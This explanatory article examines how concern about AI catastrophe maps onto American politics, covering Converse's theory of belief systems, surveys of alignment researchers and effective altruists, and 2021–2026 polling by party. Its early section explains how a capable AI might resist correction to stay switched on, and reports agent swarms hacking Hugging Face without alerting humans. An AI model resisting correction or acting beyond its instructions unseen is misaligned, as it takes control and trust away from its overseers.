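# AI alignment and the political spectrum: whether concern about AI catastrophe is conservative or liberal, and how outsiders label the people who hold it

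## What do "alignment community", "conservative" and "liberal" mean in this question?

People who worry that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control, or even end humanity, have no agreed place on the political spectrum. Some critics on the right call them left-wing, while critics on the left tend to group them with defenders of the existing economic order. In *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, a column for the conservative outlet TheBlaze, Wilcox (2026) accuses the AI company Anthropic of wrapping its ambitions in a "bizarre, left-wing ideology". He means effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. *Defective Altruism* (2022), an essay in the socialist magazine Current Affairs, dismisses the same movement as having nothing to offer to "movements for global justice". In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*,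 a review of a 2015 book by William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan objected that he sidesteps the causes of global inequality. According to the introduction to e-flux's *Stop the robot apocalypse*, a repost of part of her review, her complaint is that MacAskill takes capitalism for the solution to inequality when it is the root cause.

These critics all target effective altruism, which overlaps with worry about AI but is distinct from it. Much of the confusion comes from conflating the two.

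AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, and also the research field that works on it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Misaligned AI could pose such a risk. Developers train AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so a system can come out of training with aims its makers did not want. People can fix this in a weak system, but a system more capable than people might resist the fix, because almost any aim is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and controls resources. If it succeeded, people might never regain control. This is why many effective altruists believe, according to Forlini's *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026), that advanced AI has a good chance of destroying humanity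 unless someone finds methods to keep it obedient to human instructions and values. No AI system is known to have permanently taken control from people, but some have acted outside their instructions. TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a public-radio guide to the factions, recounts how swarms of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI software, without alerting any human.

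### The alignment community and its neighbours

The alignment community consists of the researchers, advocates and funders who treat existential risk from AI as a leading priority. Its members include Geoffrey Hinton, a deep learning pioneer who used to work at Google, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), founded by Holden Karnofsky, funds much of the work. Opponents call these people "doomers". The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) observes that most people given that label come from AI companies, academia or both, and picks Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as the best representative of the insiders. Amodei, one of the community's most prominent figures, runs a company that builds the technology he warns about, which is one reason the community is hard to sort by the usual political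 categories.

Effective altruism focused mostly on global poverty at first and turned to AI later. Forlini dates its start to 2009, when MacAskill and his fellow Oxford philosopher Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Longtermism led many members from poverty to AI. AlgorithmWatch, a critic of the idea, defines it as the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions over present concerns such as building a hospital. The Centre for Effective Altruism told New Humanist that longtermism and effective altruism are best viewed as separate philosophies, and that some effective altruists are not longtermists. People can also worry about AI without being longtermists. *AI 2027* describes how superintelligent AI could lead to extinction by the mid-2030s, and a person can object to that for the sake of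 people already alive.

The rationalist community is a loose network, much of it online or in the San Francisco Bay Area, whose members try to reason better and correct their own biases. The entry *Rationalist community* on Kris Yotam's wiki describes its borders as blurry, with a large overlap with effective altruism. One example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. TPR lists him as an effective altruist, while the wiki lists his institute as a rationalist organisation. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) traces the present form of the fear of extinction to both movements. An observer could attribute the politics of either movement to Yudkowsky.

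The AI ethics community, by contrast, concentrates on AI's current harms, such as discrimination, surveillance, the treatment of workers, and the power of large companies. Its best-known voice is Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the faults of large language models. Some members regard talk of extinction as a distraction from those harms. The two communities often want to restrain the same companies, and outsiders regularly confuse the two groups.

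The opposing side wants AI to develop faster. Effective accelerationists believe that rapid development will cure diseases and raise living standards, and that regulation mostly gets in the way. The tech right, a group of technology investors and executives allied with the American right, shares these beliefs and also wants American dominance over China. Its members include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The populist right, another part of the American right whose leaders include the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, distrusts large technology companies and often wants AI restrained.

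Coarse labels can group together people with different concerns about AI. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, notes that a tracker of American campaign money sorts AI political committees into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". The "pro-safety" category combines donors who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI with a group Gage calls AI Populists, who worry about who controls AI, not about the technology itself.

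### "Liberal" and three kinds of "conservative"

In the American sense, "liberal" means the moderate left. (In much of Europe the word suggests free markets.) Socialists such as Senator Bernie Sanders or the editors of Current Affairs are further left, so a critic can attack the alignment community from the left without being a liberal.

"Conservative" is harder, because people use the one word for a party, for a set of opinions and for a cast of mind.

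A person is conservative by party if they support the party of the right, which in the United States means the Republicans. Someone can be conservative in this way and no other. For example, *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) describes Democrats interviewed in the 1950s who voted for the Republican Dwight Eisenhower because they admired his war record, his honesty and his good family life. The better informed among them disliked that he would be friendlier to business than his opponent, but voted for him anyway.

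Conservative by ideology means holding the usual set of right-wing views. In Converse's day, an American conservative opposed expanding Social Security, nationalising industries, federal aid to education and sharply progressive income taxes. An economist who holds all these views but belongs to no party and is eager for new machines to transform the economy is conservative only by ideology.

A person who is conservative by temperament prefers to preserve what exists and is wary of rapid change. A lifelong Democrat who wants generous public pensions, and wants any new technology tried slowly in one town before it reaches others, is conservative only in this sense.

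Ordinary speakers have long mixed these meanings. In 1960 Converse's interviewers asked a national sample which party was more conservative and what they meant by that. About 37 percent could attach no meaning to the distinction. Only 17 percent gave an answer that Converse counted as broad philosophy, such as a party's attitude to change or to the power of the federal government. Close to a majority of the best answers were that conservatives save money and liberals spend it. One respondent thought the Republicans more conservative because they were "more saving with money and our natural resources". So "people who fear AI are conservative" can be true if it describes their temperament but false if it describes their party, and two people can disagree about it while agreeing on all the facts.

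### Why one opinion seems to predict the rest

Observers infer a person's whole politics from one opinion because they expect certain positions to go together. A set of such positions is a belief package. Converse's essay is the classic account of where these packages come from and who holds them.

His central term is constraint. In the static sense, constraint is how well an observer could predict a person's other opinions from one known opinion. If people who oppose Social Security reliably oppose federal aid to education too, the two opinions are tightly constrained. In the dynamic sense, constraint is the probability that changing one opinion would require a person to change another.

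Little of this comes from logic. Nobody can consistently want higher government spending, lower revenue and a healthier budget balance, yet Converse noted that the Americans who favoured more welfare services also tended to be more insistent on tax cuts. Some constraint comes from a general outlook, such as a belief in the survival of the fittest, from which many narrower opinions seem to follow. Converse thought the social sources mattered more. People in the same position in society share interests and information. A very small number of thinkers also combine ideas into systems, which everyone else receives as "packages" that come to look natural. People learn which ideas go together much more easily than they learn why. Converse expected most Americans of his time to know that communists were atheists, but doubted that more than a quarter would try to explain the connection.

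His example of the Shakers shows how an observer can misjudge a group. The Shakers were a celibate religious sect who dressed plainly, held property in common and kept away from the world. They prized machinery, and their inventions included a prototype of the washing machine. A visitor who had learned about such sects from the Amish would expect the Shakers to shun machines, because he would be applying a sound rule about one group to another. Someone makes the same kind of guess when he hears that a person fears AI and assumes that person shares the other views of the last technology sceptic he knew.

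Such guesses work much better on politicians than on voters. Using interviews from 1956, Converse classed just 2.5 percent of the American electorate as "ideologues", who judged parties and candidates by an abstract scale such as liberal to conservative, and another 9 percent as near-ideologues. The largest group, 42 percent, judged parties by how they would treat groups such as farmers or workers. He then compared 1958 candidates for Congress with the general public, using a coefficient that is 0 when one answer doesn't help in guessing another and 1 when the fit is perfect. Between pairs of domestic issues, it averaged 0.53 for the candidates and 0.23 for the public. Between issues and party preference, it averaged 0.39 and 0.11, so most voters' choice of party had little to do with their opinions on policy.

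Converse attributed this to differences in information. Politicians and activists think about politics constantly and hear which views are supposed to go together, but very little of this reaches the wider public. He describes a worker who called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for the working man, but who felt just as strongly that private business should run electric power and housing. Nobody had told him that Socialists were supposed to think otherwise. Commentators seldom notice how common this is because they mostly discuss politics with one another.

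The figures describe the American electorate of the 1950s, and some later scholars think far more of the public has a working grasp of politics. Coppock and Green (2022) found that elites' opinions are consistent across issues at any one moment, but that changing an elite's mind on one issue did not shift the others, as dynamic constraint would require. One of their experiments suggests a possible reason, which is that elites are more likely to be scolded for inconsistent positions. If so, much of the consistency that looks like reasoning from principle comes from social pressure. The American Conservative's *The Left Is Right About AI* gives some idea of how that pressure feels. In it, an editor at the magazine offers as "an embarrassing confession" that he agrees with the liberal columnist Ezra Klein about the dangers of AI, though he still uses Klein as a foil on immigration.

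### Positions, priorities and coding

A person's position is what they think about a question, and their issue priority is the problem they put first. At a conference in Washington in September 2026, Sanders and Bannon appeared as allies, both calling for significant restrictions on AI. According to TPR, Sanders asked for an immediate pause until scientists had established safety rules, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China, while Bannon asked for a slower pace, a national regulator and a complete cutoff of China's access to American AI. They share a priority, but their positions on China are nearly opposite. Two people can also agree that biased hiring software is wrong and that extinction would be worse, yet spend their careers on different problems. Anyone who knows only what a person works on has to guess their positions, usually by assuming they hold a package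 of views that commonly go together.

Ideological coding is the process by which people come to see an issue, phrase or group as belonging to the left or the right. It can reverse over time. When Converse wrote, the campaign against alcohol seemed a natural cause for the small-town Republican right, but about eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left, who argued just as well from the same doctrines. Politicians speed up coding with elite cues, which are signals to supporters about which position goes with their side. A Defense Department post from September 2026 that read "Americanism, not effective altruism" is a very clear example. Coding differs from issue ownership, which is voters' belief that one party handles a problem better than the other, because voters can regard a problem as everyone's concern and still trust one party more to deal with it.

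For AI the coding was still unsettled that month. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* found that the camps "do not follow familiar lines". Asking whether concern about AI is conservative or liberal therefore runs together four questions, each with its own kind of evidence:

1. What are the politics of the alignment community's own members? Surveys of their ideology and voting can answer this, and the answer does not settle whether their arguments are sound or whom they appeal to.
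2. Does the wider public divide by party over AI catastrophe? Polls can show this. Given how loosely most of Converse's voters tied their opinions to a party, nobody should assume that the public divides the way activists do.
3. Do the ideas and policies belong to one side by their content? This calls for comparing the arguments with what conservatives and liberals have believed on other subjects, whoever happens to be making them now.
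4. Which labels do outsiders give the community, and what do they infer them from? A label can be wrong about the members and still change how voters and politicians treat them.

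## What are the politics of the people who work on alignment?

Most people who work on AI alignment place themselves left of centre, a large minority fit neither side, and very few call themselves conservative. The evidence comes from a handful of surveys of volunteers. The most extreme figure is from AE Studio, a for-profit company that does alignment research. After Donald Trump's election victory in 2024, the company published *Making a conservative case for alignment* to share the arguments it had been making to Republican lawmakers. It reported there that over 98 percent of the effective altruists and alignment researchers it had surveyed identified as something other than conservative.

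### AE Studio's survey

That figure pools two groups with rather different politics. In the spring of 2024 AE Studio ran one survey for alignment researchers and another for effective altruists who did no technical alignment work. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, the rationalist community's main website, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. The political results in AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* come to this, with the "neither" row worked out from the other figures:

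| | Alignment researchers | Effective altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | about 125 | about 250 |
| Progressive to some extent | about 55% | about 80% |
| Conservative | 4 people (about 3%) | 2 people (about 1%) |
| Neither | about 42% | about 19% |

The figure of "over 98 percent" not conservative comes from six conservatives among some 375 people, two-thirds of whom were effective altruists. Among alignment researchers alone, about 97 percent were not conservative, but more than two in five were not progressive. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes those who were neither as politically diverse. Many of them wrote in unusual labels of their own, which the company "somewhat crudely lumped under 'Other'".

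Four people are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if AE Studio had picked its 125 researchers at random, the true share of conservatives could be anywhere from about 1 to 8 percent.

The company also measured moral values on three scales: traditionalism, compassion and liberty. Both groups put little weight on tradition. Effective altruists valued compassion significantly more than alignment researchers did, and they leaned away from liberty while alignment researchers leaned towards it. Both groups scored above the general population on openness, the personality trait that covers curiosity and a taste for new things. Alignment researchers therefore don't have much of the conservative temperament, although roughly two-thirds of them seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development.

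### The LessWrong and Effective Altruism surveys

LessWrong users have surveyed one another on and off since 2009, so the results can show change over time. They are weaker evidence about people who work on alignment, because any reader of the site can respond. In 2024, only about 15 percent of respondents who gave a field worked or studied in AI. Respondents that year were asked which political label they identified with most, and were told that no label fits anyone completely.

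| LessWrong survey | Respondents | Liberal | Social democrat | Libertarian | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,503 | 27.7% | 38.9% | 25.2% | 4.5% |
| 2022 | 186 | 27.3% | 16.4% | 33.9% | under 2% |
| 2023 | 558 | 32.3% | 22.3% | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 279 | 36.4% | 17.8% | 27.5% | 5.0% |

Libertarians, in the American sense, want government to do less in both economic and private life. They tend to side with conservatives on taxes and with liberals on drugs, which is why so many people who work on alignment are neither conservative nor progressive.

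Some of the changes in the table are artefacts of the survey. The share of social democrats fell by more than half between 2014 and 2024, partly because the 2014 list had five labels and the later ones had about twice as many, including "socialist" and "Green". If socialists, Greens and communists are counted as left-wing along with liberals and social democrats, the left had about 67 percent in 2014 and 63 percent in 2024. The share of conservatives rose from 2 to 5 percent between 2023 and 2024, but their number rose only from 10 to 13, in a survey that had shrunk by half. Libertarians came first only in 2022, when the organiser let people type in their own answers under "Other". *2022 Survey Results* calls this an "unforced error", and the organiser later suspected that it had drawn people away from the listed labels.

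Some rationalists think the community has moved to the right over the past decade. The surveys show little sign of this, since the libertarian share has barely changed outside that one faulty year. Rationalists' long-running arguments against "woke" politics may have made them look further right than they are. The 2024 results are the latest on LessWrong's list, *Surveys*, though the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) was due to close in January 2026.

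The Effective Altruism Survey is much bigger, with 2,078 respondents in 2024. It asks people to place themselves on a scale from left to right, with "libertarian" as a separate answer. About 70 percent leaned left, 11.9 percent chose the centre, 7.3 percent chose libertarian and 4.5 percent leaned right. Compared with 2022, fewer people were fully on the left and more were centre-left.

At least part of that shift came from members describing themselves as more moderate than before. The organisers followed individuals from one survey to the next to check whether left-wingers had quit after the movement's scandals. They could trace the political answers of 228 people who had put themselves on the left in 2022, and 27 percent of those had moved to the centre-left by 2024. They couldn't trace 77 percent of people on the left, only slightly more than the 74 percent of people in the centre.

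The 4.5 percent on the right is several times the share of conservatives that AE Studio found among effective altruists. One reason is that the samples differ. In the discussion under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, AE Studio's researchers described their sample as almost entirely highly engaged effective altruists, while the larger survey includes many people with weaker ties. Another reason is the wording, since someone who ticks "centre-right" may not tick "conservative".

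### Are they a "grey tribe"?

In a 2014 essay, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many rationalists read, argued that Americans belong to cultural tribes that go deeper than their parties. His Red Tribe is conservative and religious, and his Blue Tribe is liberal and mostly secular. He also mentioned a half-formed Grey Tribe of technology-minded atheists with libertarian politics, though he thought they could usually be counted as Blue. The name was still in use in 2024, when it appeared among the political labels that LessWrong users wrote in for themselves.

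Libertarians usually make up about a quarter of LessWrong, and in 2024 liberals alone outnumbered them. Among effective altruists, only about one in fourteen is libertarian. This suggests that the grey tribe is not the community's typical politics, since libertarians should be the largest group if it were. LessWrong does stand out for its ratio of libertarians to conservatives, which was more than five to one in 2024.

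The idea works better as a description of culture. In 2024, 78 percent of LessWrong respondents called themselves atheists. It also fits their opinions on particular policies better than it fits the labels they choose. The 2014 survey used a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 was the most supportive answer. The averages were 3.14 for higher taxes, 3.21 for a higher minimum wage and 3.15 for social justice. These are very moderate averages for a group in which two-thirds had chosen a left-wing label, but they hide a good deal of disagreement, because individual answers varied widely.

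The alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed seem closer to the "grey tribe" than the effective altruists it surveyed. Fewer of them are progressive, and they put more weight on liberty. This is a reason not to infer an alignment researcher's politics from those of effective altruists.

### How self-selection, place and wording affect the figures

Everyone in these surveys volunteered. One person who quit AE Studio's questionnaire partway through argued that a long form from a little-known company would put off busy senior people and leave a sample of juniors. AE Studio replied that about 80 percent of the alignment respondents had funding for their work and about 75 percent had done it for more than a year. 18 percent said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, and respondents included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. These figures are a fair answer to the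 charge that the respondents were hobbyists, but they are weaker evidence about researchers who don't read LessWrong, who had little chance of seeing the survey.

The Effective Altruism Survey has a similar problem. Nobody knows the true make-up of the movement, so the organisers have nothing to check their sample against, and they suspect that less engaged members are less likely to respond.

The result also depends on who is counted. In reply to a LessWrong question, *where does this community lean politically*, one user noted that "community" could mean everyone who reads the site or only people with a dozen popular posts. Outsiders mostly argue about a still smaller group of funders, company heads and well-known writers, and a survey average can't show that group's politics.

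The left-wing majority is less surprising given where members of the alignment community live, their age and their education. Many live in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Democrats win by wide margins. They are also young and highly educated. Of the effective altruists who named a university in 2024, almost 80 percent had attended one ranked in the world's top 200. A young programmer in Berkeley would probably be left of centre whether or not he worried about AI. These surveys don't compare alignment researchers with other programmers of the same age in the same city, so they can't show whether concern about AI itself goes with left-wing politics.

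The answer options also cause problems, because they rely on American meanings and half the respondents to LessWrong's 2024 survey lived outside the United States. A German who ticks "liberal" may mean that they support free markets. "Classical liberal", which usually means support for free markets, was one of the most common write-in labels. Small changes in wording matter too. In 2014 the organisers renamed the "socialist" option "social democratic" but kept its description, and it came out as the most popular answer.

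These labels are also a weak guide to party affiliation. In one early LessWrong survey, 66 percent of respondents were liberals or socialists, but only about 14 percent considered themselves affiliated with the Democrats, although slightly over half lived in the United States. Users who discussed the gap suggested that "affiliated" sounded like a stronger endorsement than many wanted to give, and that the Democrats look fairly conservative to Europeans.

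### Why are there so few conservatives?

More than a third of American adults call themselves conservative, a much larger share than in any of these surveys. Some rationalists attribute the gap to Berkeley's influence. They say LessWrong itself still tolerates dissent, but the people who met in person in the Bay Area gradually adopted the city's politics. Since most alignment researchers come from these in-person circles or spend time in them, a conservative who felt unwelcome there would be less likely to enter the field. One organiser of Berkeley events partly disagrees. He concedes that the local scene used to let in anyone whose friends invited them, but says events now have standards for entry, which have given rationalist spaces a culture distinct from the city's.

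This account would explain why conservatives leave or never arrive, but nobody has tested it. The members' own values might explain the shortage instead, since a group of people who are mostly atheists and care little for tradition would attract few religious conservatives in any city, even if it were friendly to them. The two explanations can reinforce each other, because a group with almost no conservatives has few people who could recruit more. Berg and colleagues compare the shortage of conservatives to the one in universities and warn that it could cause similar problems as the field does more policy advocacy.

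The surveys may also undercount conservatives. LessWrong discourages political debate, so conservatives there can go unnoticed for years. Cautious conservatives might also hesitate to state their politics in the Effective Altruism Survey, because more than 90 percent of respondents log in or give an email address. Right-leaning respondents were also harder to track from one survey to the next. About 85 percent of those who responded in 2022 could not be traced in 2024, compared with 75 percent of those on the left and centre-left. Some may have left the movement, and others may have skipped the survey or used a new address. Only about 80 of the 2022 respondents were on the right, so part of the gap could be chance.

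The number of people who decline to state their politics gives a rough idea of how many quiet conservatives there could be. In the 2022 Effective Altruism Survey, almost 200 respondents chose "prefer not to answer" to that question. If all of them were on the right, the right's share of respondents would rise from about 3 percent to about 9 percent. Conservatives who avoided the survey altogether would add to that, but there would have to be very many of them to bring the movement anywhere near the American average.

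## Does public worry about AI catastrophe follow party lines?

Few people who work on alignment are conservative, but many Americans who worry about AI are. Republicans were the more worried party until about 2024. By 2026 Democrats were more worried on nearly every question pollsters asked, including questions about human extinction. Most of the gaps are moderate, and each party has many members who worry and many who don't, so an American's vote still doesn't predict well whether they fear AI.

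### How the gap reversed

The best evidence of change comes from Pew Research Center, because it has asked Americans the same question every year since 2021. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited, from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as part of that party.

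| Year | Republicans | Democrats | More concerned party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | Republicans, by 14 points |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | Republicans, by 14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans, by 13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | Republicans, by 9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats, by 1 |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats, by 7 |

The latest figures come from a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, conducted between 22 and 28 June 2026 and reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

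Concern rose by about 15 points in both parties between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Republican concern then fell, while Democratic concern held steady for a year and then rose. The two parties drew level in 2025, which a year later looked like the point at which Democratic concern overtook Republican concern. At the time, some journalists took it for agreement. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* reported that a consensus had emerged between voters in both parties.

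Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Republicans who were more excited than concerned about AI barely changed, going from 9 to 10 percent, while the share who were equally excited and concerned rose from 31 to 40 percent. Among Democrats, the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 21 percent in 2021 to 9 percent in 2026.

Since 2023, concern has risen from 45 to 63 percent among liberal Democrats, fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans, and hardly changed among moderates in both parties. Converse would have expected this, since he thought people with a strong ideology are the first to learn which opinions go together. The shift coincided with Donald Trump's return to office and his embrace of the AI industry.

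Other polls also show Democrats becoming more pessimistic about AI. The share of Democrats who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 58 percent in 2024 to 75 percent in 2026, while the share of Republicans went from 70 to 68 percent. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported in December 2025 that 63 percent of registered voters were extremely or very concerned about AI, up 7 points in two years. Concern rose 10 points among Democrats and 13 among liberals.

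Other research also found the older pattern that Pew did. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025), a study of American attitudes to AI, cites research from 2021 that associated political conservatism with distrust of AI and reluctance to adopt it. By 2026, the parties no longer fit that pattern.

Pew's figures describe whoever belongs to each party in a given year. If Republicans who worried about AI left the party, Republican concern would fall without anyone changing their mind about AI. Party switching could explain some of the reversal, but an 18-point change among liberal Democrats in three years is probably too large for it to be the main cause.

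The evidence for the reversal is also American. In a 2025 Pew survey of people around the world, 34 percent were more concerned than excited about AI and 42 percent were equally concerned and excited, compared with 50 and 38 percent of Americans. Because these figures cover whole populations, they show that Americans are unusually worried, but not whether the left or the right is more worried in other countries, where the parties and their ties to the technology industry differ.

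### Who thinks AI could cause extinction?

Pew's question can't show who fears an AI catastrophe, because someone who says they are concerned about AI may be thinking of cheating in schools. Some polls ask about extinction directly, but their wording varies.

In 2023 polls, Republicans were at least as worried as Democrats about AI threatening humanity. The AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for safeguards on AI, found that 76 percent of voters believed AI could eventually threaten human existence. That included 78 percent of Republicans and 75 percent of Democrats, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Reuters and Ipsos found a wider gap in a survey of 4,415 adults that May. According to Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds*, 70 percent of 2020 Trump voters thought AI threatened humanity, compared with 60 percent of Biden voters.

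By the autumn of 2026 the order had reversed. ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October about possible risks from the growth of AI. Forty percent of Democrats saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 34 percent of independents and 24 percent of Republicans, according to *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, ABC's report as reprinted by The Pulse of NH. Ipsos put several of its questions to only half the sample, but even then the 16-point gap between Democrats and Republicans would be too large to be explained by chance.

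A month earlier, POLITICO and the research firm Public First had asked 2,064 adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks down the answers by 2024 vote. Among both Trump's and Kamala Harris's voters, 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Another 17 percent of Trump's voters saw a significant risk and 27 percent a moderate one, compared with 26 and 29 percent of Harris's voters. In total, 61 percent of Trump's voters and 72 percent of Harris's saw at least a moderate risk. The Blaze stressed how close the two sides were, which is fair because most people on each side saw a real danger, despite the 11-point gap.

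How many Americans fear extinction depends heavily on how pollsters ask. All these figures come from the middle months of 2026 and the autumn:

- 17 percent told Public First that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.
- 27 percent of registered voters said extinction from AI was likely, in a poll by the magazine The Argument that Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes.
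- 33 percent told Ipsos that there was a high risk of it.
- 63 percent told Public First that there was at least a moderate risk.
- 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which Quinnipiac released on 30 September.

These numbers are consistent. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent could reasonably be concerned about it, call the risk moderate, and still say that extinction is unlikely.

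Polls that ask different questions can't be joined into a trend. In 2023, 78 percent of Republicans and 75 percent of Democrats told the AI Policy Institute that AI *could eventually* pose a threat of extinction, which a person can believe while thinking the odds are tiny. In 2026, Ipsos asked about a *high* risk of extinction, and the shares were 24 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats. Comparing the two polls would suggest that Democrats' fear fell sharply, but their concern about AI rose over those years on a question that Pew repeated.

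Polls on AI and income inequality are also hard to compare. In December 2025 Fox News reported "rare bipartisan agreement" on the issue, with more than four in ten in each party expecting AI to widen the income gap. In October 2026, 66 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans told Ipsos there was a high risk of AI increasing economic inequality. The parties may have split in those ten months, but the two results can't show it, because the first pollster asked which way inequality would go and the second asked how serious the risk was.

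Comparing the parties within a single poll is safer, because everyone in it answered the same question. In both 2023 polls on extinction, Republicans were at least as worried as Democrats, but in both 2026 polls that give party figures, Democrats were more worried overall. Pew found the same reversal using the same wording each time, so the change of direction is probably real, though the size of the gap is much less certain.

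### Why do polls disagree about the size of the gap?

Some polls in 2026 found large gaps between Democrats and Republicans. In September, The Economist and the polling firm YouGov found that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

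Other surveys found almost no partisan gap. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, call AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue". When asked how risky AI would be for society, 49 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans gave one of the two strongest answers out of five. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a 5-point gap on whether AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years would be positive or negative.

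The table lists these results by date, with two rows where the choice of cut-off matters. The Quinnipiac figures come from the March release of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), not the later release with the same title.

| Poll | Dates | Sample | What respondents said | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | 9–15 May 2023 | 4,415 adults | AI threatens humanity | 70% (Trump voters) | 60% (Biden voters) |
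| AI Policy Institute | 2023 | Voters | AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | 78% | 75% |
| Eom and colleagues | 7–16 October 2025 | 2,519 adults | AI will be risky for society (two strongest answers of five) | 47% | 49% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March 2026 | 1,397 adults | Very concerned about AI | 28% | 49% |
| | | | Very or somewhat concerned | 78% | 89% |
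| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July 2026 | 1,320 adults | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 36% | 41% |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 adults | More concerned than excited | 49% | 56% |
| POLITICO/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% (Trump voters) | 17% (Harris voters) |
| | | | At least a moderate risk of it | 61% | 72% |
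| The Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September 2026 | Americans | The risks of AI are very serious | 29% | 53% |
| AP-NORC | Published October 2026 | US adults | AI is developing too fast | About half | About three-quarters |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults | High risk of human extinction | 24% | 40% |

Much of the disagreement comes from which answers analysts count as concern. In Quinnipiac's March poll, the share of Democrats who were very concerned was 21 points higher than the share of Republicans. The gap shrinks to 11 points when people who were somewhat concerned are included, because half of all Republicans chose "somewhat". A journalist could truthfully report either that Democrats were nearly twice as likely as Republicans to be very concerned or that large majorities of both parties were concerned.

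The party gap can vanish at the strongest answer, as it did in POLITICO's poll, where it was widest when the moderate answers were included. People who choose an answer as extreme as "almost certainly" about the end of humanity may have reasons unrelated to party. Some may also have clicked on it carelessly, a known problem in online polls that would add similar numbers to both sides.

The partisan gap also depends on which risk a poll asks about. In the ABC poll, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 30 points for economic inequality, 16 for extinction and 13 for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. Annenberg found a gap of 21 points over harm to the environment and 9 over harm to privacy. When a pollster asks about the risks of AI in general, respondents decide which risks to think about. Inequality and the environment have been causes of the American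 left for decades, so a Democrat who calls the risks of AI very serious may well have those in mind. The 24-point gap that YouGov found is therefore weak evidence of a 24-point gap in fear of catastrophe.

Democrats and Republicans agree more when a question names a goal that few people oppose. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The parties were about 25 points apart on whether AI is moving too fast. That complaint implies that somebody should slow AI down, which Trump has publicly opposed. Both questions bear on the alignment community's concerns, but a commentator who cited only one could make the public look either united or split.

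YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS between 16 and 18 September, just before its poll for The Economist, and the results give a different impression of the party divide. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that optimism and pessimism about AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship". Whether people expected AI to take jobs was a better predictor of their outlook. CBS was describing a general outlook, while The Economist's figure counts only the strongest answer to one question. A 24-point gap is also compatible with a loose relationship to party, since nearly half of Democrats didn't give that answer and more than a quarter of Republicans did.

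The Wisconsin result needs a different explanation, because the researchers found no gap even among the strongest answers. The survey's date probably matters most. The report came out in mid-2026, but the researchers surveyed people in October 2025, four months after Pew had found the parties level. Their result therefore agrees with Pew's for that year and can't show that the parties were still level in 2026. The researchers also began by describing AI with examples such as self-driving cars and apps that recommend music, which may have distracted people from the arguments in the news.

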